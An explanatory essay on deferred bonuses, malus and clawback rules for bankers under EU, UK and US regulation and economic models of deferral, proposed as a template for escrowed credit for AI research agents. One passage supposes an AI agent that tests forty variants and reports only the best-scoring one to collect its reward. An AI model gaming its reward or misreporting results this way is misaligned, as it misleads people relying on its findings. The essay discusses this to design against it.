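# Deferred Bonuses and Clawbacks in Banking as Models for Escrowed Research Credit

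## Why bankers' bonuses are held back, and the parallel with research credit

With deferred bonuses and clawbacks, a bank awards an employee a bonus now, pays part of it years later, and can cancel or recover the money if the business behind it goes bad. Large banks widely adopted these arrangements after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, under pressure from regulators who thought annual bonuses had encouraged reckless lending and trading. The rules cover variable pay, which depends on performance and is mainly bonuses, but not salary or fixed allowances. They apply chiefly to "material risk takers", the employees whose decisions can significantly affect the bank's risk.

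These rules exist because the gains from a banker's decision often appear years before the losses. Research has the same problem, because a striking finding earns credit when it appears and any failed replication comes later, if anyone tries to replicate it at all. AI systems now carry out research and are rewarded for what they report, so banks' experience with deferring bonuses is a possible model for rewarding these systems.

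### A loan that fails in year four

Anna, a hypothetical banker, arranges £100 million of property loans in year one. The bank immediately collects £3 million in arrangement fees and books them as that year's profit. For simplicity, assume that interest on the loans just covers the cost of funding them. There is a one-in-ten chance that a slump in year four ruins the borrowers and costs the bank £40 million. The average loss of £4 million is larger than the fees, so the loans lose money on average. But Anna's bonus is a tenth of the profit she books, so the bank pays her £300,000 at the end of year one. If she had spent the year on safe loans with £1 million in fees, her bonus would have been £100,000.

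If the slump comes, Anna may lose her job and some later bonuses, but she will not owe the bank £40 million, and could not pay it if she did. This is limited liability, the rule or fact that a person can lose no more than a fixed amount, however large the loss they cause. It allows risk-shifting, which is taking risks whose gains go to the risk-taker and whose losses fall largely on others. Anna can do this without being dishonest. She may half believe in the loans, and her pay gives her no reason to examine them more closely.

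The bank's shareholders may have no reason to stop her, because their liability is limited too, in their case by law. Suppose they have £25 million at stake behind these loans and take the fees, less Anna's bonus, as a dividend. They gain £2.7 million for certain and have a one-in-ten chance of losing £25 million, which leaves them £200,000 ahead on average. The last £15 million of any loss falls on the bank's creditors, the deposit insurer or taxpayers, so the shareholders can profit, as Anna does, from a deal that loses £1 million on average.

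### The 2009 principles

The later rules derive from the *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The Financial Stability Forum, a body of finance ministries, central banks and supervisors, published the principles on 2 April and became the Financial Stability Board the same month. The Forum concluded that banks had paid generous bonuses out of high short-term profits without adequately considering the longer-term risks that employees were creating for the firm. It called pay "one factor among many" in the crisis. In the surveys it reviewed, over 80 percent of market participants thought pay had played a part, and few thought it was the only cause.

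Anna's case is close to the Forum's own illustration, which compared a trader who ends each day with no open positions with an employee who originates long-term assets for large initial fees. If the two brought in the same short-run profit, many banks would have paid them about the same. The problem was worse for some products that had no market price, because the employees who sold them could influence the models used to value them, and banks sometimes counted expected future revenue as profit for the current year. Bonuses also rose with profits more readily than they fell. In years when a whole firm lost money, most employees at most firms still received a good part of their boom-year bonus, and managers defended this by saying that staff would otherwise leave. Because banks feared losing staff, the Forum also doubted that any of them would reform alone.

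The Forum proposed two kinds of remedy, to be used together. One is to charge for risk when setting the bonus. Anna's bank would subtract the £4 million average loss from her £3 million of fees, find no profit, and pay no bonus. This works only if the bank knows the odds, and the Forum conceded that risk measures were often crude and that employees had strong incentives to distort them. The other is to make pay depend on how the risks turn out, and to time the payment to match. A bank could put some or all of a year's bonus in "the equivalent of an escrow account", which holds money until certain conditions are met, and reverse the award if the firm, or the business the employee did that year, performed badly.

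Waiting for outcomes is a weaker remedy when failures are rare. Suppose the bank holds Anna's entire £300,000 until year five and cancels it if the loans fail. She still collects nine times in ten, so the bad loans are worth £270,000 to her on average, compared with £100,000 for the safe ones. The Forum warned that paying purely on outcomes would encourage employees to take tail risks (rare but very large losses), especially if they expected to leave soon. It therefore insisted on using both remedies, and on having directors apply judgment where the measures fail.

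Many banks already paid senior staff partly in shares, which lose value when the bank does badly, but the Forum reported several reasons why this had not been enough. Employees focused on winning the share award in the first place. Those below top management also saw the share price as almost unaffected by their own work, so they gave the shares less weight and tried to raise the cash part of their bonus. Many in the market also thought that share prices overreacted to short-term results.

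In September 2009 the new Financial Stability Board added figures in its *FSB Principles for Sound Compensation Practices Implementation Standards* (2009). Under these standards, large firms should defer a substantial part of material risk takers' variable pay, "such as 40 to 60 percent", and a larger share for the most senior, over at least three years. Employees should also commit not to buy private protection against losing the deferred money, known as hedging. G20 leaders endorsed the principles and standards at their 2009 summits in London and Pittsburgh (Financial Stability Board, 2010). The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority's *Remuneration reform* (2024) still traces Britain's regime, part of which came through EU law, to the 2009 principles, though national rules now differ on how long pay is deferred and on other details. The Financial Stability Board's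 *Supplementary Guidance to the FSB Principles and Standards on Sound Compensation Practices* (2018) applied the same tools to misconduct.

### One bonus, from award to clawback

Suppose Anna's bank follows the 2009 standards and defers 60 percent of her £300,000 bonus, which means it awards the whole bonus now but pays £180,000 of it later. The deferred part vests, or becomes hers, in three equal yearly installments.

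| Time | What happens | Anna's own so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of year one | The bank awards £300,000 and pays £120,000 at once | £120,000 |
| End of year two | £60,000 vests | £180,000 |
| End of year three | £60,000 vests | £240,000 |
| Middle of year four | The loans fail; £60,000 has yet to vest | £240,000 |

When the loans fail, the bank can act in two ways. Malus means reducing or cancelling a deferred award before it vests, and here it can apply only to the last £60,000. Clawback means recovering pay that has already vested or been paid. It could in principle apply to the other £240,000, though the bank would have to get that money back from Anna. In 2009 the Forum and the Board still wrote of clawing back pay that had not yet vested, but the Financial Conduct Authority's *General guidance on the application of ex-post risk adjustment to variable remuneration* (2023) clearly separates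 the two terms.

If the slump had come a year later, there would have been nothing left for malus to cancel. Whether malus works depends on how the deferral period compares with the discovery lag, the time between a decision or claim and the discovery that it was bad. The Financial Conduct Authority says that failures of risk management and misconduct "can take years to come to light", and it expects firms to freeze the vesting of an employee's awards during an investigation that could lead to a material cut. If the bank had begun investigating Anna in year three, it could have frozen her awards and applied malus to £120,000 instead of £60,000.

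Ordinary share awards work differently, even when they take years to vest. The Forum pointed out that employees usually forfeited unvested shares only by leaving the bank. Delay alone does not cancel an award if the loans go bad.

### Did pay cause the crisis?

Some economists and commentators rejected the diagnosis. Their favourite evidence was the losses of the chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, the two Wall Street investment banks that collapsed in 2008. Bear Stearns's chief executive held shares worth $963 million at their peak in January 2007 and got $61 million for them. Lehman's chief executive lost $931 million on paper. The critics argued that people with that much to lose must have misjudged the risks, and that a different bonus scheme would not have improved their judgment.

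*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) uses Bear Stearns' and Lehman's filings to calculate how much their executives had taken out before the firms collapsed. Between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at Bear Stearns drew about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the top five at Lehman drew about $1 billion. Their holdings at the start of 2000 had been worth roughly $800 million and $600 million, respectively. Both teams came out well ahead over the period despite the crash, and no one had to return a bonus, while shareholders who had held on throughout lost most of their money.

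Both firms in that study already made executives wait five years before selling share awards, longer than the three-year minimum the Board later set. The wait made little difference to long-serving executives, because another batch of old awards became sellable each year and they sold steadily. Bebchuk and colleagues showed that the executives had an incentive to take excessive risks, but said explicitly that they had not shown it affected any decision.

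Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that among 95 American banks, those whose chief executives had more of their own wealth tied to the share price did worse in the crisis. They measured this exposure as the dollar gain in a chief executive's shares and options when the bank's share price rose by one percent. If that gain was one standard deviation higher at the end of 2006, the bank's shares returned 9.6 percentage points less during the crisis. Large cash bonuses and option holdings did not predict worse results. The chief executives did not sell ahead of the fall, and by the end of 2008 they had lost an average of $31.5 million each, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that poor alignment between chief executives and shareholders "cannot be blamed for the credit crisis".

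Much of this disagreement comes from the dates. Bebchuk and colleagues counted from 2000, whereas Fahlenbrach and Stulz took holdings at the end of 2006 and followed trades after that. Both papers' findings are consistent with a chief executive who sold shares every year and still had a fortune in the bank when it collapsed. Both papers study only top executives, but the rules also cover people in Anna's position, several levels below.

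Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treated the two accounts as rival hypotheses: either pay drove executives to take excessive risks, or executives served shareholders faithfully and met risks they had not foreseen. They favoured the first, partly because of executives' share sales. According to *Big Payoffs Fueled Excessive Risk Taking by Top Executives*, the University of New Hampshire's summary of the work, one chief executive sold stock on more than 200 days and netted over $400 million, which Bolton thought inconsistent with confidence in the firm. Such sales are at best suggestive, because anyone with most of their wealth in a single company has ordinary reasons to sell.

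The evidence most relevant to time horizons came later, when Kolasinski and Yang (2018), in *Managerial myopia and the mortgage meltdown*, examined how soon chief executives' contracts let them sell their shares and exercise their options. Firms whose chiefs could cash out more of their holdings sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and a higher probability of financial distress. They also paid more in fines and settlements for subprime fraud. This correlation connects the timing of pay with the kind of risk that went wrong, but it doesn't establish cause, since boards that let their chiefs sell early may have been lax in other ways.

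A third view is that bankers did take too much risk, but their contracts were not the root cause. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, argue from a theoretical model that bankers do what shareholders want, and that shareholders want too much risk because the expectation of a bailout lets them borrow cheaply. Anna's shareholders are in this position, gaining £200,000 on average. If they had £40 million of their own behind the loans instead of £25 million, they would lose £1.3 million on average and would have good reason to stop her themselves. On this view, regulators should first make shareholders put in more capital, and rules about bonuses come second. This would also explain Fahlenbrach and Stulz's odd result, since a chief executive whose interests match those of such shareholders has no reason to be cautious.

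None of this shows that pay was the main cause of the crisis, and even the Forum had not claimed that it was. The case for holding bonuses back does not depend on that claim. Bebchuk and colleagues argued that even if misjudgment explained the last crisis, the incentive could help cause the next one if it were left in place.

### The parallel with research credit

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and runs research tasks and reports findings with little human help. Suppose its developer rewards it for results on the day it reports them, and it reports that a new training method cuts a model's error rate by a fifth. Four months later, another team repeats the experiment on fresh data and finds no improvement. The agent already has its reward, as Anna had her bonus, and the people who relied on the result are harmed. The agent may not have fabricated anything. Perhaps it tried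 forty variants and reported the one that happened to score best by chance. That would make the result a gamed claim, which is a research claim that scores well on whatever measure earns the reward but is not sound. On the day it is reported, a gamed claim can look just like a sound one and earn the same reward.

The equivalent remedy in research would be escrowed research credit, a reward for a research claim that the developer records at once but releases only after later checks. The upfront share, released immediately, would correspond to Anna's £120,000. Cancelling the remainder after a failed replication would be malus, and taking back credit already released would be clawback. The analogy has limits. One is that a reward may not be to an AI system anything like what money is to a banker. Still, banks and their regulators have spent more than fifteen years on how long to hold a reward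 back and what should cause its loss, both of which an escrow scheme would have to settle. The question is which of their deferral lengths and reversal terms, if any, would suit AI research agents whose claims may later fail to replicate.

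## What the rules require in the EU, the UK and the United States

The EU and the UK require large banks to defer at least 40 percent of a material risk taker's bonus for at least four years and to pay at least half of the bonus in shares or similar assets. The United States requires neither. Its main rule on recovering pay covers executives of all listed companies, banks included, and applies only when a company has to correct its accounts.

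The table gives the legal minimums, which banks may exceed. The UK and US columns show the rules in force in late 2026. The EU column shows the Capital Requirements Directive as amended in 2019 and the European Banking Authority's 2021 guidelines. A retention period is the time after vesting when an employee owns shares but may not sell them.

| | EU | UK | US (Rule 10D-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Material risk takers, with exemptions for small banks and small bonuses | Material risk takers, except at small banks; those paid £660,000 or less, with no more than 33% of it variable, escape most terms | Current and former executive officers of listed companies |
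| Share deferred | At least 40%, or 60% of a particularly large bonus | At least 40% of the first £660,000 and 60% of the rest | No requirement |
| Minimum years | Four, or five for directors and senior managers of significant banks | Four | No requirement |
| Vesting schedule | No faster than equal yearly installments | No faster than equal yearly installments | No requirement |
| Share paid in stock or similar | At least 50% of both the upfront and the deferred part | At least 50% of the bonus as a whole | No requirement |
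| Clawback period | At least the deferral and retention periods | Seven years from award, extendable to ten for senior managers | Covers pay from the three years before a restatement |

### The EU directive

The Capital Requirements Directive governs how much capital EU banks hold and how they manage risk, and its Articles 92 to 94 cover pay. Each member state must write the directive into national law and may set stricter terms. The European Banking Authority, an EU agency that coordinates national bank supervisors, issues guidelines on the details.

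Under Article 92, material risk takers include all directors and senior managers, the heads of control functions such as risk management, and the heads of important business units. Other staff also count if they earn at least €500,000 and at least as much as the average director or senior manager, and their work significantly affects the risks of an important unit.

Article 94 sets the deferral terms in the table, but it does not specify how large a bonus must be before the bank has to defer 60 percent of it. It exempts smaller banks from deferral, as well as employees whose bonus is no more than €50,000 and no more than a third of their total pay. The article also caps bonuses at fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agree. Britain abolished this cap in 2023.

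Britain wrote the 2019 amendments into its own rules in December 2020. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, adopted the four- and five-year minimum deferral periods and kept a seven-year minimum for better-paid senior managers. The PRA's *Remuneration Instrument 2025* (2025) removed the five- and seven-year minimums, so British rules are now less strict than the directive for the most senior bankers. Much of the European framework still applies. In its supervisory statement SS2/17, *Remuneration* (2025), the PRA still expects banks to follow the European Banking Authority's older 2015 guidelines wherever British rules don't differ.

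### Which British bankers have to wait

The pay section of the British rulebook, the PRA's *Remuneration*, starts from the same categories as Article 92 and adds tests based on what an employee has the authority to do. One of these could apply to Anna, whose property loans failed in year four. An employee is a material risk taker if she can approve or veto a single credit exposure worth at least 0.5 percent of the bank's core capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first) and at least £4.5 million. At a bank with £10 billion of core capital, the threshold is £50 million.

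If Anna only proposes loans and someone else approves them, she may not meet this test. But the PRA expects a bank to include anyone whose work can expose it to material risk, and to consider everyone among its highest-paid 0.3 percent. The bank decides whom to include and must record its reasons. It no longer needs the regulator's permission to leave a high earner out.

Some material risk takers are exempt from bonus deferral. The rules do not apply to anyone who earns £660,000 or less in total and receives no more than 33 percent of it as variable pay. Anna's salary of £200,000 and bonus of £300,000 keep her under the first limit, but the bonus is 60 percent of her pay, so her bank has to defer part of it. Someone who was a material risk taker for three months or less in the year is usually exempt too. Small banks do not have to defer bonuses. A bank is small if its assets average no more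 than £4 billion, or up to £20 billion if it also does little trading and meets some other conditions.

Under the British minimum, Anna's bank would pay £180,000 at once and the other £120,000 in four yearly installments of £30,000. When the loans failed in the middle of year four, £60,000 would not yet have vested, the same amount as in the earlier example, which deferred 60 percent over three years. If the loans had failed a year later, the bank could still have canceled £30,000 under the British schedule but nothing under the three-year one.

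Her bank would also have to change how it calculates the bonus. The PRA requires any performance measure used for bonuses to be adjusted for current and future risks and for the cost of capital, so the bank could not pay her an unadjusted tenth of the fees she brings in. At banks with more than £50 billion of assets, a term in an employment contract that breaks the deferral or clawback rules can be void.

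### A £1 million bonus under the old and new rules

Until October 2025, a British bank that awarded a £1 million bonus to a senior manager, such as its chief financial officer or chief risk officer, had to defer 60 percent of the whole amount, or £600,000. Vesting could not begin until three years after the award or finish until seven years after it. If the bank paid the deferred part in equal annual instalments, the manager received £120,000 on each anniversary from the third to the seventh.

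The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority replaced these terms in policy statement PS21/25, published in October 2025. The bank now defers 40 percent of the first £660,000 (£264,000) and 60 percent of the remaining £340,000 (£204,000), for a total of £468,000. The deferred amount can start to vest after one year and must take at least four years to vest in full, so the fastest schedule pays £117,000 a year. The regulators had proposed five years for senior managers but reduced this to four after consulting banks, partly to bring British rules closer to those of other countries.

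The amounts below have yet to vest just after each anniversary's payment, so the bank could still cancel them.

| Years since the award | Unvested, old rule | Unvested, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |
| 7 | £0 | £0 |

The deferred amount falls by 22 percent, but the earlier vesting matters more. The average deferred pound used to vest after five years and now vests after two and a half. If a serious failure comes to light just after the second anniversary, the bank can now cancel £234,000, down from £600,000.

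The new formula also removes a jump in the old one. The 60 percent rate used to apply to the entire bonus once it reached £500,000. A manager with a £499,000 bonus had £199,600 deferred, while one with a £500,000 bonus had £300,000 deferred and so received about £99,000 less at the start. Several banks had complained about this kind of jump. The higher rate now applies only to the part of the bonus above £660,000, just as a higher rate of income tax applies only to income above a threshold. The same formula covers directors of significant banks, who previously had 60 percent deferred whatever the size of the bonus.

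Banks with a calendar performance year have had to follow the new rules since 1 January 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*. The regulators also let banks apply the shorter schedule to bonuses from earlier years that had not yet vested, so some managers may receive old awards sooner than they expected if their bank allows it.

### What payment in shares adds

At least half of the bonus must be in what the rules call instruments, mostly shares or awards whose value follows the share price. Under the old rules, the bank had to split each of the upfront and deferred parts equally between cash and instruments. The senior manager in the example got £200,000 in cash and £200,000 in shares straight away, and £300,000 of each later.

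The new rules apply the 50 percent minimum to the bonus as a whole. The bank can pay the entire deferred £468,000 in shares, and the upfront part as £32,000 in shares and £500,000 in cash, two and a half times the old upfront cash figure. The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority defended this exchange of deferred cash for upfront cash by arguing that deferred shares respond more to the bank's performance than deferred cash does.

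Deferred cash keeps its value unless the bank decides to cancel it. Deferred shares lose value as soon as the bank's share price falls, without an investigation or decision by anyone. Even after the price has fallen, the bank can also apply malus by reducing the number of shares.

The weakness of paying in shares is that their price reflects the whole bank. Suppose the manager approved the loans that cost the bank £40 million, and the bank's shares are worth £20 billion. If their total value falls by exactly the loss, the share price drops by 0.2 percent, and £468,000 of shares loses £936. Only malus can make the penalty fit one person's decision. Shares also rise when a gamble succeeds. Where shareholders gain from too much risk, as they did with Anna's loans, a manager paid in shares gains from it as well.

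Partly for this reason, the rules call for banks to include certain kinds of debt "where possible". The bank can write this debt off or convert it into shares if its capital runs low. Its holder loses money when the bank gets into serious trouble but gains nothing extra when the share price rises. A manager paid this way has less to gain from a gamble than one paid in shares.

As under the 2009 standards, employees have to promise not to hedge their deferred pay. The British rules also forbid insuring it and require the bank to maintain arrangements to make sure employees keep the promise. The PRA considers a deal to be a hedge if a third party pays the employee amounts linked to reductions in the deferred pay.

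### Retention periods and dividends

A retention period keeps an employee exposed to the share price after malus can no longer apply. Upfront shares have no other delay, so without a retention period the employee could sell them on the day of the award, and they would differ little from cash.

UK regulators still expect a one-year retention period for upfront shares. Some banks asked them to drop it because employees saw it as another deferral. The regulators refused, pointing out that banks could now pay less of the upfront part in shares. In the £1 million example, this change reduces the amount of shares the retention period must cover from £200,000 to £32,000.

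UK regulators no longer expect a retention period for deferred shares, so a manager can sell them as soon as they vest. Before October 2025, the manager had to hold them for another six to twelve months, in line with European guidelines. That extra time is why the regulators' news release, PRA (2025), describes the reform as a cut from eight years to four, although the longest deferral period was seven.

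At the same time, the UK began allowing banks to pay dividends or interest on deferred shares and other instruments. The European guidelines do not allow this, so an employee who waits for shares under them also misses several years of income from those shares. If the manager's £468,000 is all in shares that yield 5 percent a year and keep their price, the dividends come to £23,400 in the first year and fall as the shares vest, for a total of £58,500 over four years.

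Paying dividends on deferred shares makes waiting less costly for the employee while leaving the shares themselves at risk, so a bank might need to offer less extra pay to compensate. But the employee collects some money before anyone knows how the year's decisions turned out. The Prudential Regulation Authority and Financial Conduct Authority left the timing of dividend payments to banks, which could avoid this problem by holding the dividends until the shares vest.

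### After the last installment, or after a move to another bank

The British clawback period is longer than the deferral period. For material risk takers who are subject to deferral, all variable pay, including the part paid upfront, can be clawed back for at least seven years from the award, even if the person has left. For senior managers, the bank can extend this to at least ten years if it or a regulator has opened an investigation that could lead to clawback. For lower-paid material risk takers, who are exempt from deferral, the minimum is one year, or five years for any pay the bank chooses to defer.

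The 2025 reform shortened deferral but kept the seven-year clawback period, so in years five to seven banks can now recover a bonus only through clawback. Just after the fourth anniversary, the bank in the example has now paid the manager in full, whereas under the old rules it would still have held £360,000 that it could cancel.

Employees could escape these rules by changing jobs if the new employer replaced their unvested bonuses. Banks do make such payments, known as buy-outs, and the PRA regulates them. The new bank may pay no more than the unvested amount the employee is giving up, and the replacement has to stay subject to deferral and clawback for at least as long as the original award would have. If the old bank later decides that it would have cut the award, it notifies the new bank, which has to reduce the buy-out or try to recover it.

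### The United States: recovery after a restatement

US law ties bonus recovery to the company's accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which overhauled US financial regulation after the crisis, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, to make listed companies recover certain bonuses. The SEC introduced Rule 10D-1 twelve years later, in its *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022). Under the rule, stock exchanges must require every listed company to have a recovery policy for its current and former executive officers (Adler, Ducat and colleagues, *SEC Adopts Final Clawback Rules*, 2022).

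*Is the SEC Clawback Rule Unlawful* (2025) gives the statute's two conditions for recovering pay. The company must be required to restate its accounts because they materially broke financial reporting requirements, and an executive must have received more in the previous three years than the corrected figures would have justified. Suppose a bank pays its chief executive a $2 million bonus for record profits and later finds that it overstated them. If the correct figures would have produced a $1.2 million bonus, the bank has to recover $800,000, whether or not the executive was at fault.

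The rule covers two kinds of restatement. In a "Big R" restatement, the company reissues past accounts because they contained a material error. In a "little r" restatement, it corrects a past error that was too small to matter then but would distort the current year's figures. In either case, the company has to check whether any executive was overpaid. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule Restatements and Related Clawbacks Quarterly* reports that the share of restating companies disclosing such a check rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 38 percent in 2025, though a company that checks may not recover any money.

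Anna would keep her whole bonus under Rule 10D-1. She isn't an executive officer, and her loans would not lead to a restatement, because the bank correctly recorded the fees in year one and the loss in year four. The rule covers reports that were wrong when the company made them, whereas British malus also covers decisions that turned out badly. A research claim that fails to replicate arguably looks more like a wrong report, because the failure casts doubt on what was originally reported.

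Rule 10D-1 remains in force, though the SEC is reconsidering related requirements. Its commissioners held a roundtable on executive pay in June 2025, and Mayer Brown's *SEC Sends Three Rulemaking Proposals for OIRA Review* (2026) lists clawback requirements among the areas they identified for possible reconsideration. On 13 November 2026 the agency proposed a wide revision of its executive pay disclosure rules, summarised in a press release, SEC (2026). The full proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would change how companies report clawbacks, but its list of rules to amend does not include Rule 10D-1. The disclosure changes are not final, and Morrison Foerster advises companies in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) to keep preparing their 2027 filings under the current rules.

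### The American bank rule that never arrived

The Dodd-Frank Act also contains a provision closer to the European approach. Section 956 required six federal agencies to write joint rules for financial institutions with at least $1 billion in assets. The rules were to ban incentive pay that encourages inappropriate risk-taking, either because it is excessive or because it could lead to material financial loss (Troutman Pepper, 2024). Institutions would also have to disclose their pay arrangements to their regulator.

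The agencies proposed a detailed version in 2016 but never adopted it. It would have required the largest institutions to defer 60 percent of their senior executives' annual incentive pay for at least four years and to keep that pay subject to clawback for seven years after vesting. Four of the six proposed it again in 2024, but section 956 requires the agencies to act together, and the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did not join.

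The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the four agencies behind the new proposal, withdrew it in March 2025, as ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported. By September, the SEC had moved the rule from its short-term to its long-term agenda, and the blog post *Reg Flex Agenda* (2025) described the rule as dead for now.

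## How long pay should be held back

The longer a bank holds back a bonus, the more it learns about the work that earned it. But employees value money less the longer they have to wait for it, so a bank that waits has to promise more. Hoffmann and colleagues used this trade-off to derive a formula for the best payout date. In their model, when a regulator forces the bank to wait longer than that, a moderate minimum delay can make managers more careful, but a very long one makes them less careful. British regulators have changed the delay they require several times, basing it first on the length of business cycles and later on records of how long banks took to discover bad decisions.

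### How survival reveals effort

The model has one bank and one manager. At the start, the manager decides how much effort to put into managing risk. Effort is a burden to the manager, and shareholders cannot see it. More effort lowers the bank's failure rate at every later date. Until the bank fails, it earns the same steady income however much effort the manager made, so shareholders can learn about effort only by watching whether the bank survives.

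Shareholders learn slowly whether a manager was careful. Suppose a careful manager leaves the bank with a failure rate of 2 percent a year and a careless one leaves it with 6 percent. After one year, the carefully run bank has a 98 percent chance of still being in business and the other has a 94 percent chance, so survival is weak evidence of care. After four years the chances are 92 and 79 percent, so survival is stronger evidence. Because the manager has limited liability, shareholders can't impose a fine if the bank fails. They can only withhold pay, so the cheapest contract pays a bonus only if the bank survives to a set date.

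The manager's impatience limits how long shareholders should delay pay. Shareholders discount future money at the market interest rate, r, while the manager discounts it at a higher rate, r + Δr. A bonus due after t years therefore costs shareholders exp(Δr·t) times what it is worth to the manager. If Δr is 0.25 a year, a bonus due in four years costs them 2.7 times its value to the manager.

### The best payout date

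Let S(t) be the probability that the bank survives to date t, and let a be the manager's effort. Informativeness, I(t), is the proportional increase in S(t) from a small increase in effort, ∂ log S(t)/∂a. It is zero at the start, when no bank has had time to fail, and rises from then on.

Suppose a bonus due at date t is worth B to the manager today. A little more effort makes the bonus more likely and raises its value at the rate B × I(t). The manager works up to the point where this gain equals the cost of a little more effort, c′(a). To get effort a, shareholders must therefore offer

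B = c′(a) / I(t).

Better evidence allows a smaller bonus. But a bonus worth B to the manager costs shareholders B × exp(Δr·t), so their cost is

c′(a) × exp(Δr·t) / I(t).

Waiting longer reduces this cost as long as informativeness is growing at a faster percentage rate than Δr. The cost is lowest when the two rates are equal:

d log I(t)/dt = Δr.

In the simplest case, the failure rate is constant at 1/a, so a is the average number of years until the bank fails. Then S(t) = exp(−t/a) and I(t) = t/a². (Hoffmann and colleagues write t/a, which gives the same payout date.) Informativeness grows in proportion to time, so its percentage growth rate is 1/t, and the best payout date is 1/Δr. With Δr at 0.25 a year, that is four years.

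Each row below gives the manager the same incentive. The amounts are present values, scaled so that the four-year contract costs the bank £100,000.

| Bonus due after | t·exp(−0.25t) | Cost to the bank | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.78 | £189,000 | £147,000 |
| 3 years | 1.42 | £104,000 | £49,000 |
| 4 years | 1.47 | £100,000 | £37,000 |
| 7 years | 1.22 | £121,000 | £21,000 |
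| 10 years | 0.82 | £179,000 | £15,000 |

The second column shows how much incentive the bank gets for each pound it spends. Paying a year early makes little difference, but waiting seven years raises the cost by 21 percent, and waiting ten years is nearly as wasteful as waiting one. The manager would always prefer the shorter wait, because the bank then has weaker evidence and must offer a more valuable bonus.

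The value of 0.25 is only an illustration, though surveys give it some support. Fortune's *Time to rethink long-term incentives for executives* (2012) reported that executives discounted future pay by roughly 30 percent a year, while most companies used 5 percent in their accounts, a gap of 25 points. PwC's *Video transcript* (2024), on the consulting firm's survey of executives at UK listed companies, gave a lower discount of 18 percent a year, compared with 20 percent in 2012. If companies still use 5 percent, the gap is 13 points and the best payout date moves from four years to nearly eight. None of these surveys gives separate figures for traders or loan officers like Anna.

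### When the manager could earn more elsewhere

The four-year contract in the table is worth £37,000 to the manager. Suppose a rival's offer forces the bank to provide a package worth £49,000. The bank would do better to offer a larger bonus sooner than to add salary. A bonus worth £49,000, due after three years, gives the same incentive as the four-year bonus and costs the bank £104,000. Keeping the four-year bonus and adding £12,000 of salary would cost £112,000 in total.

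A high outside option therefore brings the payout date forward and limits how shareholders can get more effort. If the manager has no better offer, shareholders can increase the bonus, delay it, or do both. But when the outside option already determines what the package must be worth, they can strengthen the incentive only by waiting for better evidence. More effort then always means a later payout, and this link determines whether regulation works.

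### A legal minimum as a tax on the employer

When a regulator sets a minimum deferral period, shareholders still choose the manager's effort through the contract, and they can respond by changing the bonus or the salary. Hoffmann and colleagues treat the minimum as a tax on shareholders that raises no revenue. The rule can't make any level of effort cheaper to obtain, because shareholders could already defer pay for longer. It raises the cost of some levels but not others, and shareholders move toward the levels it taxes less.

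Suppose the law now requires the bank that pays a £49,000 bonus after three years to wait three and a half. The longer wait gives the bank stronger evidence, so a bonus worth £42,000 is enough to get the same effort. The bank makes up the other £7,000 in salary to keep the manager, and its total cost rises by about £4,000. Higher effort costs no more than before, because the bank would have waited three and a half years for it anyway. If the increase in the minimum wait is small enough, shareholders respond by asking for more effort.

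A moderate minimum wait therefore works reliably when the outside option is high. Otherwise, the result depends on when evidence about effort arrives. With a constant failure rate, the best payout date is 1/Δr for every level of effort, and a minimum slightly above it doesn't change effort. Hoffmann and colleagues also studied a family of cases in which the failure rate varies over time. A slightly longer wait reduced effort when the evidence came mainly early, and a longer wait increased effort when it came mainly late.

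This makes a single rule for everyone hard to defend. A trader's alternative may be a hedge fund that the rules don't cover, so regulation doesn't change how attractive it is. But if a banker's alternatives are all at other regulated banks, the rule makes rival offers less attractive too. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that applying the same minimum to traders, managers and chief executives would backfire for at least some of them.

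### Why a long minimum backfires

Getting more effort usually takes a bigger bonus, and a bigger bonus costs more to defer. In the table, a ten-year minimum deferral adds £79,000 to the cost of the contract. If the bank settled for a lower level of effort that would cost £50,000 without the minimum, the minimum would add only about £40,000. Shareholders can therefore reduce this added cost by asking for less effort, and they save more when the minimum is longer. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that as the minimum grows without limit, the effort shareholders choose falls to zero, whatever the outside option and however the evidence arrives.

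When the banker's outside option is high, lengthening the minimum deferral period first raises effort and eventually lowers it. Up to the turning point, shareholders avoid the tax entirely by asking for the higher effort that suits the longer wait. Beyond it, they accept some of the tax and replace part of the bonus with salary, which the law doesn't defer. An increase in upfront salaries after a new rule is therefore a sign that the minimum is too long. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) found some evidence of a shift toward fixed pay at British banks.

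The best minimum deferral is the payout date that goes with the level of effort society would want, provided this date comes before the turning point. Whether it does depends largely on capital, meaning how much of their own money shareholders have at stake. If they have a lot at stake, they already want nearly enough care, and a modest minimum can close the gap. If they have little, the required wait is beyond the turning point, and deferral alone can't achieve the desired effort.

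### Clawback that reaches only the bonus

Regulators who required deferral also added rules for cancelling and recovering bonuses, but in this model those rules change nothing. Hoffmann and colleagues use "clawback" mostly to mean malus, the cancelling of a bonus before it is paid, because they think recovering money already paid is hard to enforce. Shareholders who have to wait until year four to pay a bonus will use the evidence that arrives by then and make the bonus depend on the bank surviving that long, even without a rule requiring it.

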